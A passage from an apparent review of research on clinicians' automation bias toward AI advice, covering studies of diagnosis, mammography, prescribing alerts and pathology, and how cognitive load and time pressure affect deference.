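Even this smaller effect is uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and between cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 3 points in the other direction to 37 points (P = .09), so the results are compatible with anything from no deference to a great deal of it.

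Doctors and software were especially likely to make the same mistakes in this study because the researchers had picked difficult cases. The assistant also had only the conversation to work from, so if a doctor didn't ask about a symptom, both lacked that information.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. Newer models would probably give doctors wrong advice less often, but a comparison would still be needed. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

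The effect can remain large even when measured against a comparison group. In the prescribing experiment with medical students, the share who prescribed the dangerous drug was 30 percentage points higher with faulty alerts than with none.

### Changes of mind that the AI did not cause

Comparing a clinician's answers before and after advice doesn't fully solve the same problem, even though each clinician serves as her own control, because people also change their minds for other reasons. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found this in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Their 13 readers, three professors and ten residents (doctors in specialist training), diagnosed ear disease from 100 photographs of eardrums. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs with an AI model's answers beside them.

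Across 1,300 pairs of diagnoses, the readers corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, while the model alone scored 95%.

In 33 of the 46 cases where a reader changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, the AI's answer had matched the original diagnosis, so the reader can't have been deferring to it. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the ordinary variation in how one person reads the same image on different days. Only the other 13 changes, or 1% of all the diagnoses, came after the AI had given a different answer from the reader's correct one.

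The published counts also show that readers followed the AI more often when it was right. The AI contradicted a reader's correct first answer between 41 and 46 times, so readers switched to the AI's wrong answer in about three out of ten of those cases. When the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, they switched at least 84% of the time.

Practice or memory may explain some of the gain, because every reader worked without the AI first. Day-to-day variation can also turn wrong answers into right ones. The researchers used only photographs on which two ear specialists had agreed, which probably left out many hard cases. Readers were not short of time, since they had a minute per photograph and typically took three seconds.

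### Cancers the AI missed

The studies so far mostly concern wrong answers that were shown to clinicians. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when an AI system overlooks something. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included many of the product's mistakes: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had marked.

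When the AI missed a cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This is stronger evidence of harm than the drop in the earlier mammogram experiment, because the same readers read the same images with and without the AI.

The AI's false alarms on normal mammograms did not do similar damage. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of these mammograms alone and 39% with the AI. The images looked suspicious to both people and software, and readers' false-alarm rate on them was about 79% without the AI and 61% with it. Someone who knew only the second figure would wrongly conclude that the AI had misled readers.

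The reason false alarms fell is less clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Readers may also have been less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the drop in false alarms.

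Eye tracking showed that on the missed cancers, readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). A difference that small seems unlikely to explain a drop of 32 percentage points in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and then dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, much as the students in the life-support simulation opened readings without taking them in.

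In this test the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, far more than a screening programme should expect. In the Swedish screening trial, where researchers did not add extra AI mistakes, readers with AI support found more cancers overall than pairs of readers without it, even if they overlooked some because the AI missed them.

### Learning from patients' recoveries

A clinician might also discover that a tool is wrong by seeing how her patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn this way. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, using an invented disease and an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. A supposed AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. For each one, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the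 patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The 105 physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Since the two groups differed only in their labels, the labels must have caused the gap. A gap of that size would mean about five fewer recoveries among every 30 patients with the less favourable label.

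In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating was 0 for both.

Following the labels also made it harder for physicians to judge whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had little evidence of how such patients did without the drug. Physicians gave the drug an average rating of 70 for this group, when the correct rating was 50. For the other group, in which they left about 13 patients untreated, their average rating was 51. But having more untreated patients did not prevent the error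 in the second experiment, where physicians left 19 of the "less sensitive" group untreated and still thought the drug worked.

Vinas and colleagues had no group of physicians who worked without labels, so it is unclear whether the labels encouraged treatment in one group, discouraged it in the other, or both. Physicians' belief that an ineffective drug worked also cannot be attributed entirely to the AI, because people often overrate treatments for conditions from which most patients recover anyway.

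Relying on the labels at the start was also reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to suspect the system. By the sixtieth patient they had some reason to suspect it, but the labels still influenced their judgement of the drug. Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who liked AI or thought this system reliable to be more influenced, but they found no such pattern in the first experiment, the only one that measured these attitudes.

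### What experience changes

More experienced clinicians generally follow advice less. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

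The doctors in Goddard's study changed their answers mostly when they were unsure of them, but confidence may not be the whole explanation. Doctors with more years in practice changed fewer answers, even though they were no more confident than their colleagues and their prescriptions were no more accurate, either before or after they saw the advice. They may have had more settled habits. They also seemed to abandon fewer right answers after seeing wrong advice, though with only 26 doctors this difference could have been chance.

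Clinicians become less accurate when they resist good advice. In the ear study, the professors accepted 66% of the AI's answers that contradicted their own, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right only 42% of the time. The professors had been well ahead of the senior residents without the AI, but as a result of resisting its advice they fell behind with it, scoring 90% to the senior residents' 94%. There were only three professors, so one who often rejected the AI's answers could account for much of the difference.

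Junior residents, by contrast, were right only 17% of the time when they rejected the AI's answer, which suggests that they were poor at spotting its mistakes. Telling them to be more sceptical would probably have made their diagnoses worse.

Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions.

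### Why the rates differ

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Where the wrong advice came from | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard | Researchers planted it | 30% | Doctor's answer just before the advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers planted it | 30%, after ten right suggestions | Other images with right suggestions |
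| Cusacovich and colleagues | Real assistant, on difficult cases | 38% | Consultations with hidden advice |
| Yi and colleagues | Real model | 5% | Reader's answer three months earlier |
| Taib and colleagues | Real product, on cases that included many of its mistakes | 47% | Reader's answer six weeks earlier |
| Vinas and colleagues | Researchers invented the labels | Labels carried no information | Patients with the other label |

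A high share of wrong advice gives clinicians more chances to go wrong, which raises the number of errors per hundred cases. It may also make them more cautious, which lowers the share of wrong advice they accept. Most of the doctors in Goddard's study noticed that some of the advice was dubious, but even the four who called it unreliable each changed between two and four answers after seeing it.

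Researchers can plant a wrong suggestion in a case that clinicians would find easy, so a clinician who gives the wrong answer has probably followed the suggestion. Real software tends to make mistakes on cases that also mislead clinicians, who might have given the same wrong answer on their own. Agreement with real mistakes is therefore likely to overstate deference more than agreement with planted ones, unless researchers measure how clinicians answer without the advice.

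The timing of the clinician's own judgement probably matters as well. The doctors in Goddard's study committed to a prescription moments before they saw the software's, and they changed their answers in only 22.5% of cases. The radiologists in the planted-mistake experiment saw the suggestion before making their own judgement, so it could shape what they looked for. The ear doctors and the NHS readers had also judged first, but weeks or months earlier, which was too long before to hold them to their answers. Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of timing, because the tasks and the advice also differed.

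### Setting the losses against the gains

A tool that sometimes gives wrong advice can still improve clinicians' decisions overall. Goddard's doctors changed 27 right answers to wrong ones but corrected 68 wrong ones, and the share of right prescriptions rose from 50% to 58%. The doctors in Madrid listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions and in 65% when they could not.

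In both studies, wrong advice influenced clinicians almost as much as right advice. Doctors in Goddard's study switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 19% of the cases with right advice, and from right to wrong in 17% of the cases with wrong advice. In the Madrid study, seeing a suggested diagnosis made doctors more likely to give it first, by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 17 when it was wrong. Doctors were still more accurate overall with the advice because it was right more often than it was wrong.

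If clinicians give way equally often to right and wrong advice that contradicts them, the effect on their accuracy is simple to calculate:

**G = f × (a − h)**

Here *G* is the change in the share of right answers, *a* is the tool's accuracy, *h* is the clinician's accuracy alone, and *f* is how often the clinician adopts the tool's answer when the two disagree and one of them is right. Cases where both are right cancel out, so *a* − *h* equals the share of cases that only the tool gets right minus the share that only the clinician gets right. For Goddard's doctors, *a* was 0.70, *h* was 0.50 and *f* was about 0.37, so the formula predicts a gain of about 7 percentage points. The actual gain was 8.

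Deferring to a tool without judging each piece of advice therefore still helps when the tool is more accurate than the clinician, as in the earlier invented example of 100 cases, but does harm when it is less accurate. Clinicians who can tell good advice from bad, as the ear doctors partly could, will do better than the formula predicts. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test.

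The same tool can therefore help in hard cases and do harm in easy ones. Cusacovich and colleagues found a gain of 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of their cases and a loss of 8 points in the easiest. The true contrast is probably smaller, because they judged difficulty by how often doctors without the assistant got a case right, from only about three attempts per case. A case that those doctors got wrong by chance would count as hard, and the assistant would then appear to have helped with it.

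They also checked whether the assistant's effect depended on how many consultations a doctor had completed in the previous two hours. The assistant seemed to help less after a busy spell, but this could have been chance (P = .08). Even if the pattern is real, the change in overall accuracy doesn't show whether busy doctors accepted more of the assistant's mistakes or ignored more of its good suggestions.

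## Cognitive load and deference

The Madrid researchers judged how busy a doctor was by counting recent consultations, which is a poor guide to cognitive load. Six patients with sore throats may demand less attention than one with heart failure, kidney disease and a new rash, and that one patient will tax a newly qualified doctor more than a consultant. Counts of patients, orders or mouse clicks measure the amount of work, which hospitals need to know when planning rotas, but a clinician with a high count can have a low cognitive load, or the reverse.

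### Defining and measuring load

Psychologists divide cognitive load into two parts. *Intrinsic load* comes from the task itself, mainly from how many pieces of information a person has to consider together. *Extraneous load* comes from how the task is presented, including poor layout, distractions and interruptions. When a doctor chooses an antibiotic for the woman with Lyme disease, having to hunt for the pregnancy in the last line of the record adds extraneous load, which a tidier screen could remove. The doctor would still have to consider the infection, the pregnancy and the effects of each drug together, which is intrinsic load.

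The best-known measure is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure from 0 to 100, along with their effort, their frustration and how badly they think they did. They then compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the score is a weighted average:

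**W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15**

Here each *r* is a rating and each *w* is the number of times the person chose that scale. Suppose a nurse rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 50, poor performance 40 and physical demand 20, and chooses those scales 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times respectively. Her score is 1,000 / 15, or about 67.

This score counts time pressure as part of load and combines the effort the nurse chose to make with the effort her patients required, but these need to be separated here. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues review the debates over how researchers define and measure mental workload in human-computer interaction, where the questionnaire is popular, in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*

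Researchers can also give people a small extra task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. This method doesn't rely on people's memory of how hard they worked, but the extra task adds some load. Measuring physical signs such as blink rate and pupil size avoids that problem, though these signs also respond to bright light and tiredness.

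Some studies therefore use more than one measure. In *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload* (2019), 38 junior doctors used one of two versions of a record system to deal with abnormal test results. One version had a separate folder for patients who had missed a follow-up appointment after a critical result, with instructions on what to do next. The other put all abnormal results in a general folder and gave no instructions. The researchers measured load with the NASA-TLX and blink rates. Most of the difference between the versions was in extraneous load, although the instructions may also have saved doctors some of the thinking.

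### Competing tasks and complacency

The evidence linking load to over-reliance comes largely from research on flying. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do a tracking task and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system watched for malfunctions. Sometimes the automation missed one, and the person was supposed to notice and step in. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been steadily reliable missed far more of these failures than people whose automation had varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very well, however steady the automation had been. Steady reliability apparently made people complacent only when they also had other work to do.

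Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew the same conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such experiments. They add that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Someone who has several tasks and a reliable automated aid for one of them will attend mostly to the others, which is often sensible as long as the aid works.

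A nurse who cares for four patients while monitors track their heart rhythms is in much the same position as the participants in the flying experiments. Those experiments do not show whether cognitive load makes a doctor choosing a drug more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, because the software's advice concerns the problem she is already thinking about.

### Longer cases and interruptions

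An Australian experiment directly tested the link between cognitive load and deference by having 120 medical students each prescribe for nine patients. Three cases were short, three were short with an interruption, and three were long. Within each set, one case had no alerts, one had correct alerts and one had faulty alerts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reported the errors in all nine cases. A later analysis of what the students looked up left out the three cases with interruptions.

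A short case had three drugs and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result, while a long case had eight drugs and nine other facts. A student who checked every drug against every other drug and every fact would make 12 comparisons in a short case and 100 in a long one.

The interruption came while students were looking at drug information. They had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before they could go back to prescribing.

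| Type of case | Dangerous drug prescribed: no alerts | Dangerous drug prescribed: correct alerts | Dangerous drug prescribed: faulty alerts | Harmless drug left out: no alerts | Harmless drug left out: faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Short, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Long | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

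Faulty alerts did a great deal of harm in all three types of case. To find out whether load made the harm worse, we need to compare how much the faulty alerts added to the errors students made anyway:

**D = (errors with faulty alerts − errors with no alerts) in harder cases − (the same difference) in easier cases**

If load increases automation bias, *D* should be positive. Subtracting the errors made without alerts matters because load can also cause mistakes unrelated to the software.

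Faulty alerts increased omission errors by 33 percentage points in short cases and 27 in long ones, so *D* was about −7. It was about −9 for interruptions. *D* was also negative for commission errors, but partly because students without alerts left out more harmless drugs in the long cases. Lyell and colleagues compared errors under faulty alerts directly and found no significant difference between short and long cases or between interrupted and uninterrupted ones.

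These estimates are imprecise. The researchers chose the number of students to detect a 25-point difference between faulty alerts and no alerts, not a subtle effect of load. A rough calculation from the published counts and P values suggests that long cases could have increased omission errors due to automation bias by up to about 7 points without the experiment showing it, but probably not by much more. Nearly four in five students missed the danger even in short cases with faulty alerts, which left limited room for load to add to the errors.

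Another weakness, which Lyell and colleagues point out, is that the extra drugs and facts in long cases seem to have made the danger little harder to spot. Students without alerts prescribed the dangerous drug almost as often in short cases as in long ones. The students typically finished a long case in about five and a half minutes, so they cannot have checked all 100 pairings with equal care. They may have relied on recognising a familiar danger, which would depend less on the length of the list.

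Goddard's experiment with general practitioners avoids this weakness. A panel of practitioners had rated the difficulty of each case, and without advice her doctors did significantly worse on the difficult cases than on the medium ones. Lyell and colleagues note that difficulty still had no effect on commission errors. But Goddard had only 26 doctors, so she could also have missed a modest effect.

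Of the 120 students, 116 were interrupted in the case with faulty alerts, so the result for interruptions does not depend on a few unusual students. However, the interruptions may have been unusually mild, which could have affected the result. Students had unlimited time to remember what they had been doing, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. Lyell and colleagues suggest that these cues helped students resume their work, and that more demanding competing tasks might have had a different effect. On a real ward, an interruption can take a doctor away from the screen.

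Lyell and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which harder tasks did make people worse at monitoring an automated system. The easier version used gauges with the danger zones marked, while the harder version showed only numbers, so people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. This made each check harder. Lyell and colleagues' long prescribing cases mainly gave students more checks to make, and each drug still had its own page in the reference.

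### The students' cognitive load

A second paper from the experiment, *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018), reports direct measurements of the students' cognitive load, which was significantly higher in long cases than in short ones. The long cases were therefore more taxing, but automation bias did not detectably rise.

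The study tested whether high cognitive load caused automation bias, but students who made omission errors had significantly lower load than those who avoided them. Load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not. In the long cases, students also had lower load with alerts than without them.

Lyell and colleagues interpret the low load as a sign that students who missed the danger put less mental effort into the task. They call this the behaviour of a "cognitive miser", someone who prefers an adequate, quick way of thinking to a slower, more accurate one. Students who made omission errors also spent a smaller share of their time reading the drug reference (25%, against 28% for the others), which fits this interpretation.

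They call it curious that there was no difference for commission errors. A false alert may have given every student something to think about, including those who eventually obeyed it. A missing alert left students free to move on without thinking about the dangerous drug.

### Load in the systematic review

These results seem at first to conflict with Lyell and Coiera's review of 40 studies, which looked at how hard automated output was to verify. They concluded that automation bias appears to be associated with the cognitive load of a decision, not only with multitasking, and suggested that efforts to reduce the bias might focus on reducing load. The review and the first paper on the prescribing experiment, which Lyell and Coiera also co-wrote, both came out in March 2017.

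The review found the bias in people with only a single task, which is good evidence against the older view that it appears only when tasks compete for attention. The first prescribing paper adds further evidence, because most of its students followed faulty alerts even in short cases without interruptions or other tasks.

The review's evidence that load contributes to automation bias is weaker. Lyell and Coiera inferred the role of load from how complex each task was to verify, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Diagnosis, for example, may produce more automation bias than monitoring because it imposes more load, but it also requires more specialist knowledge, and the right answer is often less obvious.

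The two papers can both be right if the difficulty of each check matters more than the number of checks. A long drug list has many easy checks, and a doctor with enough time can do them one by one. An obscure diagnosis may need only one check, but the doctor has to keep a dozen findings in mind at once to do it. The first prescribing paper mostly tested the effect of more checks, while the review mostly compared tasks whose checks differed in difficulty.

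### Does load cause deference, or deference lower load?

Cognitive load plausibly causes deference, and the flying experiments support this for people who monitor one system while operating others, but the prescribing experiment does not support it for a single decision. Many researchers nevertheless assume that load has this effect. Goddard's systematic review listed workload, task complexity and limited time among the conditions that influence automation bias. *MDEF-AI*, a recent framework for evaluating clinical AI, treats it as established that high extraneous load increases automation bias by using up the mental resources needed for critical evaluation.

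The opposite explanation is that deference lowers load. A clinician who skips checking has less to do and less to keep in mind. Suppose the nurse with a NASA-TLX score of 67 stops checking the software's recommendations. Her ratings for mental demand, time pressure and effort each fall by 20 points, and everything else stays the same. Her score falls to 51, although her ward is just as busy. A researcher who compared her with a colleague who still checked would find that she had the lower load but made more mistakes.

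This could explain the pattern among the students, and their load dropped when they had alerts in long cases, which is direct evidence that advice can save effort. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Lyell and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern among students who made errors without alerts and so had no software to defer to. Some of them may have put little effort into the task for other reasons, such as boredom or lack of interest, which would have produced both low load and missed dangers.

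*Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments* describes conflicting results in which automation sometimes reduces workload, sometimes increases it and sometimes leaves it unchanged.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found the reverse of the students' pattern in American military pilots. Seventeen pilots performed four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. They could turn the automation on unprompted or wait for a prompt to use it. They were more likely to follow prompts when their workload was higher. Leaving the automation on for longer improved their performance but did not reduce the workload they reported. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it.

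If accepting help had mainly lowered the pilots' load, those who followed prompts should have reported less load. The result therefore fits better with load causing acceptance, though following a prompt may also have created extra work. The pilots were accepting help with a task rather than a conclusion about a patient, and the help was usually worth having.

The source of the load may also matter. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which concerns AI systems that sometimes decline to give advice, cites research in which people took less advice when it was harder to process. It proposes that for people who consider themselves experts, much of the burden comes from repeatedly deciding whether to trust the AI, while for others the burden is the problem itself, which the AI's guidance relieves.

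A hard case could make clinicians rely on advice, while a long or confusing recommendation could make them ignore it. Suppose a junior doctor on a busy night receives two recommendations about an unfamiliar illness. She may accept the one that gives a drug and a dose because the illness is too hard to work out herself, but skip the one that gives four paragraphs of reasoning because reading it would take too much effort. A study that recorded only her total load would find no consistent effect on whether she follows advice.

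### Separating the two explanations

Measuring load at the end of a case cannot separate these explanations, because load and deference could each affect the other. A doctor might accept the software's answer because she is overloaded, then finish with a low load because she accepted it, and her final score would make it look as if she had never been under strain.

A better experiment would assign load at random and create it with a task separate from the advice. For example, clinicians could judge the same set of cases while keeping track of new messages about other patients, with many messages for half the cases and few for the rest. Accepting the software's advice would not reduce the number of messages. In each condition, some cases would come with no advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. The researchers would first need to confirm that more messages led to more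 mistakes on the cases without advice, to show that the added load was large enough to matter. They could then calculate *D* in the same way as for the prescribing experiment.

Including correct advice would show how load had changed clinicians' response to advice. If clinicians under load accepted more of all the advice, they would be relying on it more but might still do better overall. If they accepted more wrong advice but not more correct advice, they would have become worse at telling the two apart.

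To test whether deference lowers cognitive load, researchers could require half the clinicians to open the relevant evidence before answering and let the others choose whether to open it. A quick response test at several points in each case would measure spare attention before and after the advice appears. If skipping the evidence reduces effort, clinicians who are free to skip it should have more spare attention than the others after the advice appears, but not before.

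The experiment would have to be large, because *D* is a difference between two differences and so has a wide margin of error. If responses varied about as much as the medical students' did, reliably detecting a 10-point increase in automation bias would take roughly 500 participants, four times as many as in the prescribing experiment. Giving each participant many cases would also help, since load may affect whether people learn from the software's mistakes. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) addresses this possibility, and its subtitle reports "selective pathway effects", meaning that load affected only some of the ways people update their trust.

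### From students in a simulation to clinicians on a ward

The medical students were 24 years old on average. More than half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of experienced doctors. But nearly everyone begins prescribing with about this much knowledge, and the experiment is good evidence that faulty alerts can mislead a new doctor who isn't overloaded.

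Experience could weaken or strengthen the effect of load. An experienced doctor who recognises a dangerous combination at once has little need to keep its parts in mind, so the same case will impose less load on her and leave her more attention for noticing the software's mistakes. But she is also likely to be responsible for more patients, and after years of mostly correct advice she may have learned not to check it. The aviation research gives some reason to expect that experts remain vulnerable when several tasks compete for their attention, but it does not show how much competing work a ward doctor can handle before her checking suffers.

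The students also had no time limit and no competing task, apart from a single interruption in some cases. They were told to treat each case as they would a real patient, but their mistakes could not harm anyone. Some may have made less effort than they would on a ward, which could help explain why low load was associated with missed dangers. On a ward, concern for the patient might keep a doctor checking for longer, and she would then be more likely to run out of attention than to make too little effort.

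## Time pressure

Clinicians often have to hurry, unlike the medical students in the prescribing experiment. The time limit needed to create pressure depends on the task. Ten seconds may be almost enough for an expert to judge a familiar kind of image, while several minutes may be too little to search the medical literature. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) created pressure by giving 109 clinicians and final-year medical students three, six or nine minutes to look up each answer.

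### Ten seconds per image

The most direct test of clinicians using AI advice under time pressure comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this estimate before some genetic tests, which can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. All but three of the experts were qualified pathologists, and just over half had more than 15 years' experience.

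The experts first judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen, next to examples of the cells it had classed as tumour and non-tumour. The estimates came from a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but experts could still answer after the countdown ended. The researchers chose ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot test averaged ten seconds per image, so most participants probably had less time than they wanted.

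| Result | No timer | Ten-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in negative consultations, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI improved the estimates overall. The timer seemed to make experts less accurate when they worked alone, but the evidence is weak because the difference only just reached significance in a one-sided test (P = .045). With the AI, they were just half a point less accurate under the timer. The AI may have protected them from the effects of haste, but the difference in the timer's effect between the two rounds could easily have been chance (P = .46).

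### Weight of advice

The reliance figures in the table come from a later analysis of the same experiment by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They build on a standard measure called *weight of advice*, which compares how far a person moved towards the advice with how far away it was:

**w = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)**

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose a sample contains 18% tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and she settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5.

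Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. This pathologist's first estimate was correct by that rule and her final one was wrong, which makes this a negative consultation. The laboratory might now sequence a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. Any weight above 0.25 would have moved her estimate over the threshold.

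Psychologists use the term *anchoring* for the way people's estimates move toward a number they have seen, such as the AI's 40%. One explanation is that people start from that number and adjust it until the answer seems right. Someone in a hurry would stop adjusting sooner and end up closer to the number.

Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is usually sensible, so a weight of 0.5 is not in itself a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically gave advice a weight of only about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54.

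The standard measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the change. If the pathologist's second estimate had been 15%, she would have moved away from the advice, but her reliance would still be 5 / (5 + 25), or 0.17. Random changes between the two rounds therefore count as reliance.

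The researchers also estimated separate weights for the AI's figure and the expert's first estimate. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts seem to have given poor advice less weight but not ignored it. The difference may exaggerate how well they told good advice from bad, because a second look at an image tends to correct a poor first estimate, bringing it closer to good advice even if the expert ignores the advice.

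### As many errors, but larger ones

In 560 estimates with the AI, the experts made 38 negative consultations (about 7%) and 29 positive ones, in which they moved with the AI from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side. By this standard the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the difference could be due to chance and the average error fell. The average error can fall without an expert crossing the threshold, as when she corrects an estimate from 70% to 55%.

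Like Goddard's 5.2%, the 7% is a share of all estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, for example, the experts made 140 estimates with wrong advice, and the rate among those would be 27% (38 of 140).

Some of the 38 may also have been ordinary variation between estimates made two weeks apart, like most of the correct diagnoses that readers abandoned in the ear study. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that judged the images twice without AI. Counting how often experts crossed to the wrong side when the AI agreed with their correct first estimate would give a rough idea of that variation.

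There were 19 negative consultations with the timer and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are small. A rough calculation suggests that the timer could have raised the rate from 7% to about 11%, or lowered it to 3%, without the experiment showing it.

Errors were 8 points larger with the timer, which the researchers take as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They report no significance test for this difference. Each group had only 19 errors, and these varied widely, so errors under the timer could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 points smaller to about 21 points larger.

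They suggest that heavier reliance on the AI may have made these errors larger. In the negative consultations, average reliance was 0.58 without the timer and 0.65 with it. This increase can explain only a small part of an 8-point difference. Even if the advice had been 50 points from the first estimate, an extra weight of 0.07 would have moved the final estimate by just 3.5 points.

The best-supported effect of the timer is the rise in reliance across all the images, from 0.48 to 0.54 (P = .017). Experts may have leaned more on advice because they were hurried, but less consistent estimates could also explain the rise. Experts had the timer for the same images in both rounds, so their first estimates of those images were hurried too. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, and the measure would count the extra variation as reliance. A group that worked against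 the timer in both rounds without AI would show how much of the rise this explains.

### When the AI supports a wrong estimate

Negative consultations leave out one way that bad advice can do harm. Suppose the pathologist had first estimated 30% for the sample with 18% tumour cells, and the AI suggested 35%. She might have corrected herself on a second look, but the AI's figure now seems to confirm her mistake. This is *false confirmation*, in which a wrong output supports a wrong human judgement. It can't count as a negative consultation because her first estimate was already wrong.

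Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for false confirmation in the same experiment. They cite an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong decision after the AI agreed with it, and those cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

The pathology experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was wrong in the same direction as their own and within 15 points of it, and 0.43 when it was further away. Their confidence averaged 3.9 on a five-point scale in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

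False confirmation would produce these differences, but they are weak evidence for it. When two figures are close together, it is hard to tell which one a final estimate came from. The researchers also selected the first group of cases partly because the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the AI, which alone would make the experts seem to have followed the AI.

In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the experts' first estimates seemed to matter less under time pressure. Without the timer, each extra point between the AI's figure and the first estimate was associated with an extra 0.65 points between the AI's figure and the final estimate. With the timer, this fell to 0.56. The researchers had expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, because people under pressure often rely on what they already believe.

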